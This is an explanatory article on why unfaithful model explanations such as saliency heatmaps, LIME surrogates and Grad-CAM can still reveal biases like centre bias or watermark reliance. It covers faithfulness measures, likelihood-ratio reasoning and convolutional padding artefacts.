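# Unfaithful explanations that still help users by revealing model biases

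## What are a faithful explanation and a useful one?

Machine-learning models such as image classifiers and language models return an output without readable reasons, so researchers have built methods to explain it. The explanation may be a coloured overlay on a photograph, a list of weighted words or a passage of written reasoning. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached the output. Many explanations do this badly, but an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it helps a person find a real bias in the model.

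In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph "dog", and a heatmap meant to show which parts of the picture counted towards the label highlights the dog's flank, in the middle of the frame. The network in fact recognised the dog by its ears and muzzle, and the highlight comes from the method that drew the heatmap. The heatmap is therefore wrong about this decision. But its user has seen a dozen such heatmaps, all bright in the middle, and she begins to wonder whether the dog's position matters. She moves the dog into a corner, and the classifier's confidence falls. She tries other pictures and finds that the classifier does badly whenever the dog is off-centre. Her finding is correct, and she would not have thought to check without the heatmaps.

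### Scores and attributions

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a numerical score for each class it can recognise. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a patch, a word) a number for its contribution to the output. A heatmap is an attribution for an image, drawn as a coloured overlay. There are several ways to calculate attributions, and they measure different things.

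Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and draw its size as brightness. A pixel in this gradient map is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. The map therefore describes the score only for images very close to the original, where a straight-line approximation is good enough.

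Occlusion is cruder and easier to understand. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still in view, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball".

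Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM*, which works on a network's feature maps, coarse grids that show where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is blocky, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, but according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), such maps carry more information about the particular class than noisy pixel gradients do.

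*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME removes random subsets of the words or image patches, runs the classifier on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the inputs closest to the original. The attribution is the linear model's weights, limited to a fixed number of words or patches.

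### Model bias

A model is biased when its outputs depend systematically on something that should not decide them. The cue is the input feature that the biased model depends on. Whether something should decide the outputs is a judgement from outside the model, and people make it on two different grounds.

A cue is illegitimate in the statistical sense when its link with the right answer is an accident of the data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages kept out of training. LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Testing accuracy on more data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because the accidental link is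 there too. Google's People + AI Research group makes the same point with two cat-and-dog classifiers that are hard to tell apart on a test set of 50 images. Checking them for an unintended bias requires a different collection of images.

In the social sense of bias, a cue is illegitimate because it is a person's group or stands in for one. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

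The doctor-nurse network was biased both statistically and socially, which is why repairing one bias repaired the other. The two can also occur separately. A lender's model that uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity might predict well on every sample anyone collects and still be socially biased, while a preference for centred dogs is a statistical bias that treats no one unfairly.

### Faithful to what?

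Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did to reach its output. "What the model did" can mean the steps of its internal computation, or only how its outputs change with its inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations, layer by layer.

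An explanation can match a model's behaviour but misdescribe how the model computes it, much as two programs can sort the same list by different algorithms. Olah's informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) gives a small example. The model computes absolute values by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. To explain it, Olah trained a transcoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input with as few active components as possible. When a single input made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a component just for that input, which supplied the memorised answer. The original model has no such component and processes that input like any other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a related failure in a toy logical model, where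 the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the behaviour. The usual pressure towards few active components encouraged the replacement.

Conversely, an explanation can be right about activity inside a network and wrong about what the network's label depended on. In a picture of a car that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the strongest feature map near the top of the network responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

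The user with the off-centre dogs needs to know only how the model behaves. Her conclusion is about inputs and outputs, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what the network computes in between. An engineer who wanted to remove the preference by editing the network would also need to know what happens inside it.

### Measures that disagree

Even for behaviour alone there is no agreed measure. The best-known pair for text comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations. Let $x$ be the whole text, $R$ the words that the explanation picks out, and $m$ the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for $x$. Then

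$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text with the chosen words deleted. If the chosen words mattered, deleting them should hurt, so high comprehensiveness counts as faithful. If they were enough for the prediction, keeping only them should cost little, so *low* sufficiency counts as faithful (the name points the wrong way).

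*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model on which these measures conflict. Dividing the model's scores by 20 turns them into probabilities, and the full input then gets a probability of 1.00.

| Features the explanation picks | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
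|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Features 2 and 3 rank best on sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 rank best on comprehensiveness. Features 1 and 2, in the last row, are the top two of an attribution that predicts exactly how far the score falls when any single feature is removed. That attribution is therefore perfect on a third measure, infidelity, but it ranks last on the other two.

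Such reversals also occur in trained models, though the gaps can be small. DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews to compare gradients with attention weights, which determine how a network mixes information from different words. Averaged over several explanation lengths, gradients scored better on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) and attention scored better on sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better).

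Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims about the model, not because they are noisy measurements of a single quantity. A set of highlighted words might mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. One claim can be true while the other is false, and the highlighting doesn't show which one is meant. They rewrote eight existing measures in a common form with three choices that vary between measures: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score supports the explanation, and how to combine the results. On this view, searching for the one correct measure is misguided, and anyone who picks a measure has to justify it by how the explanation will be used.

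The argument is persuasive for the cases it covers, attributions and highlighted inputs, but it leaves two problems unresolved. First, all eight measures use only the model's scores on original and altered inputs, so an explanation could do well on every one and still misdescribe the internal computation. Second, an input with half its words deleted may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case part of any drop in score comes from the text being unusual. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

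### Plausibility, and faithfulness by degrees

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she believes reflects the program's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents that reasoning, she may be worse off than with no explanation. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing even when the prediction it explains is wrong.

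They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test its faithfulness. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report how well it fits their own idea of the task. Plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely, as they did on the film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues measured plausibility by how well each method agreed with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Attention scored 0.417, while LIME scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 of random scores. Yet LIME beat attention on both faithfulness measures.

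Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to declaring methods simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation a person can understand is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it departs from the model. They called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed grading how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. Grad-CAM shows why degrees are needed. Selvaraju and colleagues checked its maps against occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM was still far from faithful, but they concluded that it was more faithful than an older gradient method, which scored 0.168.

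### Four ways of being unfaithful

A low score on some measure does not show what went wrong, and the kind of failure may matter more than its size to someone looking for a bias.

Some explanations omit a factor that influenced the model's output. A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) examines cases in which a bias flips a model's answer, and counts the chain of thought as faithful only if it explicitly mentions the bias as a factor. A chain of thought that fails this test may still consist of sensible remarks about the question. An explanation method can also be unable to represent the relevant factor. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains the label by removing patches of the image, so it can't identify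 the sepia tone as the reason, because no patch or set of patches corresponds to the tone.

Other explanations mention the right factors but simplify how they combine. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from American lending, where a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a score among features, assigns 2 of the 4 joint points to each factor. A notice with room for two reasons will then name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting *either* of the unnamed factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. Separate numbers for each factor cannot show that two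 factors matter only in combination, and LIME's linear models have the same limitation.

An artefact is a pattern in an explanation that comes from the explanation method or the network's architecture rather than from anything the model learned. Grad-CAM's arithmetic can create one. For example, a feature map might have two cells, each with an activation of 4, where the class score rises with the left cell (gradient 1) but not with the right one (gradient 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradients to a single weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by it, so both cells come out at 2. The two sides of the heatmap are then equally bright, although a slight change to the right cell would not affect the score. The brightness over the invented dog's flank would also be an artefact, and researchers dispute how much of the brightness in the middle of actual heatmaps is one.

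At the extreme, an explanation can help users even if it is unconnected to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, distrust those with silly ones, and make better decisions than before, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. The system would need information about which answers were right, and users would benefit because the highlights pass it on.

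### Useful for what?

Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task, compared with having no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system helps people decide when to accept an answer but not find a bias. The lending notice would help someone who wants the responsibility for a refusal divided up more than it would help the applicant, who wants to know what to correct.

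It is easy to forget to compare an explanation with having no explanation at all. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to judge from heatmaps which of two networks was more reliable, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale where 2 meant that the better network was clearly more reliable, ratings averaged 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM. Without heatmaps, a worker would have seen two identical answers and could only have guessed, so the maps evidently helped. The doctor-nurse case is weaker evidence, although it concerns an actual bias. Nobody tried to diagnose that network without heatmaps, and counting the men and women in the training pictures might have led to the same fix.

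For someone looking for a model's biases, an explanation is useful if it helps her identify real ones more often than she would from the inputs and outputs alone. It misleads her if it leads her to believe in a bias the model does not have, or to conclude that a biased model is unbiased. The definitions do not settle whether explanations with higher measured faithfulness help her more, so this has to be tested by experiment. The questions to answer are how an explanation that is wrong about the computation can lead someone to a true belief about a bias, when it does so, and how often it leads to a false belief instead.

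## How can an explanation that misdescribes the computation still be evidence of a bias?

The user in the invented example had seen a dozen heatmaps, all of which were bright in the middle and misdescribed why the network output "dog". Such heatmaps could have helped her in three ways. They might look different for models with a centre bias than for models without one, which would make them evidence of the bias, just as a rash is evidence of an infection without describing the virus. An explanation might also approximate the model, matching its outputs through a different calculation. Or it might only suggest an idea, which she then checks for herself.

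### Evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let $B$ mean that the model has the bias and $E$ that the explanation looks the way it does. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(\text{not } B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid \text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second is the odds before seeing the explanation. $E$ is evidence about the bias if it is more common, or less common, among models with the bias than among models without it, whether or not it describes how the model works.

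Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of classifiers have a centre bias, so the prior odds are 0.25. Central heatmaps appear for 90% of the biased models. They also appear for 60% of the unbiased ones, partly because photographers put dogs in the middle and partly because some networks give central heatmaps even before training. Seeing a central heatmap therefore multiplies the odds of a bias by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, to 0.375, which raises the probability from 20% to only 27%.

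Now suppose the user also runs a random-weight control, which applies the same heatmap method to an untrained copy of the network. She checks whether the trained network's heatmap is clearly brighter in the middle than the control's, rather than just whether it is bright there. Say this happens for 70% of biased models and 10% of unbiased ones. The likelihood ratio is 7, so the odds of bias rise to 1.75, which is a probability of 64%.

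| What the user sees | Models with the bias | Models without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bias (was 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright centre | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| No bright centre | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Clear excess over the control | 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% |
| No clear excess | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 8% |

The excess misses more biased models than the plain heatmap does, but it is better evidence when it appears, because unbiased models rarely show it. The plain heatmap is more useful for ruling out a centre bias than for finding one. To know this, the user needs some idea of how often the pattern appears without the bias, which a heatmap alone doesn't show.

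Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, also treat reading an attribution as a diagnostic test. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs, and linear, meaning that features which don't interact get the attributions they would get alone. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients between a baseline input and the actual one, are two popular methods that meet both conditions. In model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, two models can have the same attribution and behave quite differently, so no test based on such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether the output depends on a feature near a given input.

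In the worst case, then, the likelihood ratio is no better than 1. Users don't usually face the worst case, so an attribution could still be good evidence about the models people actually train. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over models, in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend querying the model many times instead, which can answer the question directly.

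How much a user can learn from an explanation also depends on which models she considers possible. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible behaviour on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the user knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small. The gradient is correct in both cases, so an explanation can be accurate about the model and still provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, the reverse of the invented heatmaps. The proofs concern tabular data and extend to any finite number of explanations.

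Experiments with planted cues give some idea of how strong the evidence is in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. These networks came to rely on the watermark. The probability that they scored a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on pictures with the same watermark proportions, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The researchers also trained some networks on pictures where half of each class had the watermark, and others on pictures without it.

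Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of the average pixel, however the network had been trained. Some networks had learned to rely on the watermark and others had been trained with it equally common in both classes, but this difference explained only 2–3% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance. Clark and colleagues did not calculate likelihood ratios, but so much overlap implies that the ratio for a single picture is not far above 1. The methods highlighted the watermark most in networks trained without any watermarks, so a highlighted watermark would be slight evidence against reliance if those networks were the comparison.

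Whether an explanation reveals a bias depends on both the method and the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a tag to images and trained some networks to rely on it and others not to. They scored each network's heatmaps by visual similarity to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 for networks that did not, which is a usable difference. On dog photographs, the averages were 0.79 and 0.77. Plain gradients on the dog photographs scored 0.71 with reliance and 0.76 without it, so a user who took a marked tag as a sign of reliance would have done slightly worse than one who ignored the heatmaps.

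### Why more heatmaps may not help

The invented user can count her twelve heatmaps as separate evidence only if, once she knows whether the model is biased, one heatmap gives her no further information about the next. She could then multiply twelve likelihood ratios of 1.5 to get about 130, which would raise her probability that the model is biased from 20% to 97%. But if the brightness comes from the network's architecture, it will be in all twelve heatmaps, and she should still be close to the 27% she would reach from one.

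Averaging the heatmaps has the same problem. Write the brightness at the centre of heatmap $i$ as

$$h_i = s + a + e_i$$

where $s$ comes from the model's dependence on position, $a$ is an artefact that is the same in every heatmap, and $e_i$ is a random error that averages zero. The mean over $n$ images is $s + a$ plus an error whose typical size is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error for one image and the errors are independent. If $\sigma$ is 0.4, a hundred images reduce the error to 0.04. With no centre bias ($s = 0$) and an artefact of 0.3, the average settles near 0.3. Ten thousand images would give the same answer more precisely, and the user would become surer of a bias that isn't there.

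SmoothGrad has the same limitation. The lecture notes *Saliency Maps* describe it as an average of gradient maps over noisy copies of one image. Averaging smooths out whatever varies between the maps and keeps whatever the maps share.

Shared artefacts do occur. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* reports that the heatmaps of untrained convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are bright in the centre even when the inputs are random. The earlier *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared a network trained to estimate age from hand X-rays with a copy whose weights were random. For one of the X-rays, the two networks' heatmaps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method, are virtually indistinguishable.

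A random-weight control estimates $a$, so subtracting its average from the trained network's average gives an estimate of $s$. This works if the artefact is equally strong in both networks, which is doubtful. According to *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, training moves some of the brightness towards the object, so the artefact may be stronger in the untrained copy. The subtraction would then remove too much and could hide a real bias. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can also confound the comparison, since highlighting the object may be correct for the untrained network too. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, Guided Backprop did as well as plain gradients.

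These are reasons to interpret the control carefully, but it should still be included. Heatmaps are not the only explanations that need one. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that common scores for explanations of language models' internal features were similar for trained and random networks, and they argue for routine randomised baselines.

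In the watermark experiment, some networks relied on the watermark, and others were trained with it equally common in both classes. The brightness of the watermark in the heatmaps differed only slightly between the two groups, but averaging over many images made the difference statistically clear. A user who had only a network that relied on the watermark couldn't make this comparison. They would see a bright watermark in every heatmap but wouldn't know how bright it would have been without the reliance.

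### Approximation

LIME's linear model is a surrogate for the classifier: it just adds up one weight for each patch or word. A neural network doesn't work like that, but the two can still respond alike. Take an invented classifier that first checks for a watermark and then applies one of two separate rules to the dog's face, depending on what it found. The surrogate has no such steps. Fitted to all four combinations, with equal weight for simplicity, it gives

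$$\text{probability of "dog"} \approx 0.125 + 0.65 \times \text{watermark} + 0.15 \times \text{face}$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Picture contains | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark and face | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Watermark only | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| Face only | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.125 |

The surrogate misdescribes every step of the calculation, but its output is never more than 0.025 away from the classifier's. Its weights also correctly show the bias, since adding the watermark raises the classifier's output by 0.60 or 0.70, far more than adding the face does.

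For linear classifiers, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that, with enough samples, LIME's weight for each patch equals the change in the classifier's score when the original patch replaces its blanked-out version. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) has a similar result for tabular data, where LIME's average weights are proportional to the classifier's partial derivatives.

Most classifiers of interest are not linear. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how badly the surrogate fits the altered inputs and reporting this to the user, which takes little computation and would catch some of the failures. They also warn that a feature can matter near one input but not in general. A bias is systematic by definition, so a heavy weight on the watermark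 in one picture doesn't establish it.

However, a surrogate can fit a classifier well and still give weight to the wrong cue. Suppose another invented classifier depends only on the watermark, giving 0.9 with it and 0.1 without. The watermark belongs to a photographer who likes blue backdrops. Of 50 pictures with the watermark, 45 have a blue backdrop, and of 50 without it, 5 do. An analyst fits a surrogate to these 100 pictures using a list of features that includes the backdrop but not the watermark, which is faint. The classifier's average output is 0.82 with the backdrop and 0.18 without, so the backdrop gets a weight of 0.64. The surrogate comes within 0.08 of the classifier's output for 90 of the pictures, but repainting the backdrop would not change that output. If the list had included the watermark, the same fit would have given the watermark a weight of 0.8 and the backdrop zero.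 If the watermark and backdrop had always appeared together, no surrogate fitted to these pictures could have separated their effects.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a linear model of health data that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. A version of Shapley values that accounts for how features usually go together still gave body mass index some importance. This misdescribes the computation, but the paper points out that it could be useful, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through others that correlate with it. For the lender's model that uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, an attribution to ethnicity would correctly identify the social bias even though ethnicity isn't an input. It wouldn't tell the lender which input to remove.

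*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, warns that correlated inputs can distort the surrogate and, through it, the explanation. LIME partly avoids this by removing patches independently, so that a backdrop can disappear while the watermark stays, but it has to fill the gaps with something. *LIMEtree* (2020) tried two fillings on a photograph of a husky in snow, which Ribeiro and colleagues had used to suggest that snow mattered. When every patch but one was filled with its own average colour, the classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. When those patches were filled with black instead, "Siberian husky" came first at 59% and "Eskimo dog" fell to 9%. A patch of snow filled with its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow, so LIME had not really removed the snow. The paper therefore doubts that the explanation showed the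 snow to be important.

### Suggestion

An explanation can also help by giving someone an idea to test. If the test is sound, the conclusion rests on the test, so the explanation's accuracy matters much less. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) recommends that business researchers use explanations this way, as a source of hypotheses that remain provisional until tested with other methods.

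Anthropic's researchers used explanations in this way when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had trained one language model to describe a target model's internal activations in words, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not require the descriptions to be true, and many contained false claims about the text the target model was reading.

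The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. They mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The team suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. This confirmed the hypothesis, and would have done so even if most of the descriptions' details had been invented.

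Accuracy still matters because every false lead takes time to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' general themes were more often right than their specifics, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several points in the text. They advise looking for these themes and recurring claims, then validating them by other methods.

A suggestion is also useful only if the user would not have thought of it anyway. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the Russian answers to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. Three of the researchers had worked on the autoencoders. One model listed the faulty training data among its first three hypotheses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. Three other published cases gave similar results. The people who wrote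 the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but the results weaken the claim that the explanations were needed.

Karvonen and colleagues think that choosing between hypotheses is the harder part. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. On average, the agent predicted no better with any of three tools for reading the model's activations, including the autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. The tools changed some of its answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled it or missed the relevant information.

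An explanation that has no connection with the model cannot be evidence of a bias. It looks the same whether or not the model is biased, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and it should not change the user's estimate of the probability of bias, however many examples she sees. Clark and colleagues included such a case, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use any network. Its output resembled the attribution maps and clearly marked the watermark. Someone who saw it might wonder about the watermark, remove it from some pictures and discover that the classifier relied on it. The filter would have helped her only by suggesting something to test, and she might have had the same idea from looking at the photographs.

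## What does a heatmap concentrated on the centre of images show?

A heatmap can be bright in the middle for three reasons, only one of which is a bias in the model. First, photographers put their subjects in the middle, so an accurate heatmap for a photograph of a dog will usually be bright there. Second, the network's architecture or the explanation method can brighten the middle whatever the image contains, which is a centre bias of the heatmap. Third, the model may recognise central objects better, or give them more weight, than the same objects elsewhere, which is a centre bias of the model. These causes can occur together, and both kinds of centre bias come partly from how convolutional networks treat the edges of an image.

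### Centred subjects

Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, plotted the positions of labelled objects in MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The objects cluster in the middle of the frame and seldom appear near its edges. The clustering is harder to measure in the many other collections that lack records of object positions, but the researchers expect it in any collection of pictures taken by people.

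Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, tested how well a heatmap can score just by being centred. For each of 1,000 photographs, they used the same heatmap, a round blob that is brightest in the middle of the frame and fades outwards (a centred Gaussian). The blob depends on neither the photograph nor the network. They scored it and five published explanation methods on standard measures of faithfulness.

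One of these measures, insertion, starts with a grey picture and restores the original pixels, starting with the brightest in the heatmap. The score is the average probability that the classifier gives to its label along the way, so a high score means that the highlighted pixels are enough for the prediction. The blob scored 0.74. A random heatmap scored 0.45, and only one of the five published methods beat the blob, with 0.75. Another measure cuts out the smallest box around the brightest pixels and enlarges it. The score is lower, which is better, when the box is small and the classifier still recognises what is in it. The blob scored −0.97, beating all five published methods, the best of which scored −0.85. The blob did badly on a third measure, deletion, which removes the brightest pixels first.

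Gupta and colleagues suspected that the blob did well because the objects were in the middle, so they repeated the test on corner crops, which push the objects off-centre. On the box measure, where lower is better, the blob's score rose to 0.458, far worse than the published methods, which all scored −0.25. The insertion scores are less clear. The blob's score fell from 0.74 to 0.62, but the random heatmap's fell by almost as much, from 0.45 to 0.35, and the blob still beat three of the four published methods. This may be partly because the crops were mild. Each was a 180-pixel corner of a 256-pixel picture, so it still contained the middle of the original photograph, about 71% of the way across.

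Even so, the experiment shows that a heatmap can score well on a faithfulness measure without any connection to the model. When photographs have their subjects in the centre, a high score for a central heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap describes the model.

### How convolutional networks favour the middle

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds the products to get one output. A 3-by-3 kernel covers an interior pixel in nine positions, so that pixel contributes to nine outputs. If the kernel has to stay inside the image, a corner pixel contributes to only one.

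Most networks reduce this disadvantage by surrounding the picture with a border of zeros, so that the kernel can overhang the edge. With this zero padding, a corner pixel contributes to four outputs. But the disadvantage grows from layer to layer, because the outputs that a corner pixel reaches are themselves near the corner and have fewer routes onwards. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues, in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, measure the effect by counting the routes from each pixel to the network's last layer. Their way of counting gives these numbers for a large picture:

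| 3×3 layers | Routes from a central pixel | From a corner, no padding | From a corner, zero padding | Corner's share with zero padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2 | 81 | 1 | 25 | 31% |
| 3 | 729 | 1 | 169 | 23% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1 | 0.3 billion | 9% |

The disadvantage also spreads inwards with depth, because each padded 3-by-3 layer widens the disadvantaged border by one cell of that layer's grid. Deep networks shrink the grid several times, usually by half, so one cell in a later layer corresponds to many pixels of the original picture. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Alsallakh and colleagues calculate a border 180 pixels wide. Pictures for such classifiers are commonly 224 pixels across, so the border covers the whole picture. Every pixel therefore loses some routes, though those in the middle lose the fewest.

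This affects a gradient map because the gradient at a pixel is the sum, over all routes from that pixel, of the product of the weights along each route. In an untrained network the weights are random in sign, so the products partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of routes. Ignoring the network's ReLU steps, a corner pixel with 9% as many routes as a central pixel has a gradient roughly 29% as large. The gradient map is therefore brighter in the middle before the network has learned anything.

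The gradients in such a map are accurate, because the untrained network's output does respond more to central pixels. But the architecture causes this central brightness, so it is not evidence that the trained network has learned to prefer dogs in the middle of the image.

Other kinds of padding change the pattern. Circular padding joins each edge of the picture to the opposite edge, which gives every pixel nine positions under the kernel and removes the effect. Reflecting the picture at its edges also gives every pixel nine positions, but a corner pixel passes through only some of the kernel's cells. Alsallakh and colleagues warn that both methods can create other artefacts, for instance by treating unrelated pixels as neighbours.

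Zeros at the border also weaken the activations there directly. *AdaSpot* (2026) describes a system that spots events in sports videos and uses an internal heatmap to choose which part of each frame to examine at high resolution. With zero padding, the heatmaps on tennis videos generally tracked the ball but were weaker near the borders. Because the system acted on the heatmaps, this centre bias affected its behaviour, and it avoided the edges of the frame even when the ball was there. Padding that repeats the outermost pixels avoided the problem.

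The bright area need not be exactly central either. *Mind the Pad* (2020) fed an all-zero picture to a network that detects traffic lights. The internal feature maps should have been uniform, but they had patterns along the borders that differed between the four sides. Alsallakh and colleagues trace one such asymmetry to the size of the picture. When a picture is 256 pixels wide, ResNet-50 leaves out padding at the right and bottom whenever it shrinks the grid, which moves the favoured area up and to the left. A picture 257 pixels wide avoids the problem.

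### Heatmaps from untrained networks

Before researchers had an architectural explanation, they noticed that heatmaps of untrained networks could look convincing. The main early study was *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It compared trained networks with untrained ones, and it also replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one block at a time, from output to input, and recorded how each method's heatmaps changed. If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change it considerably.

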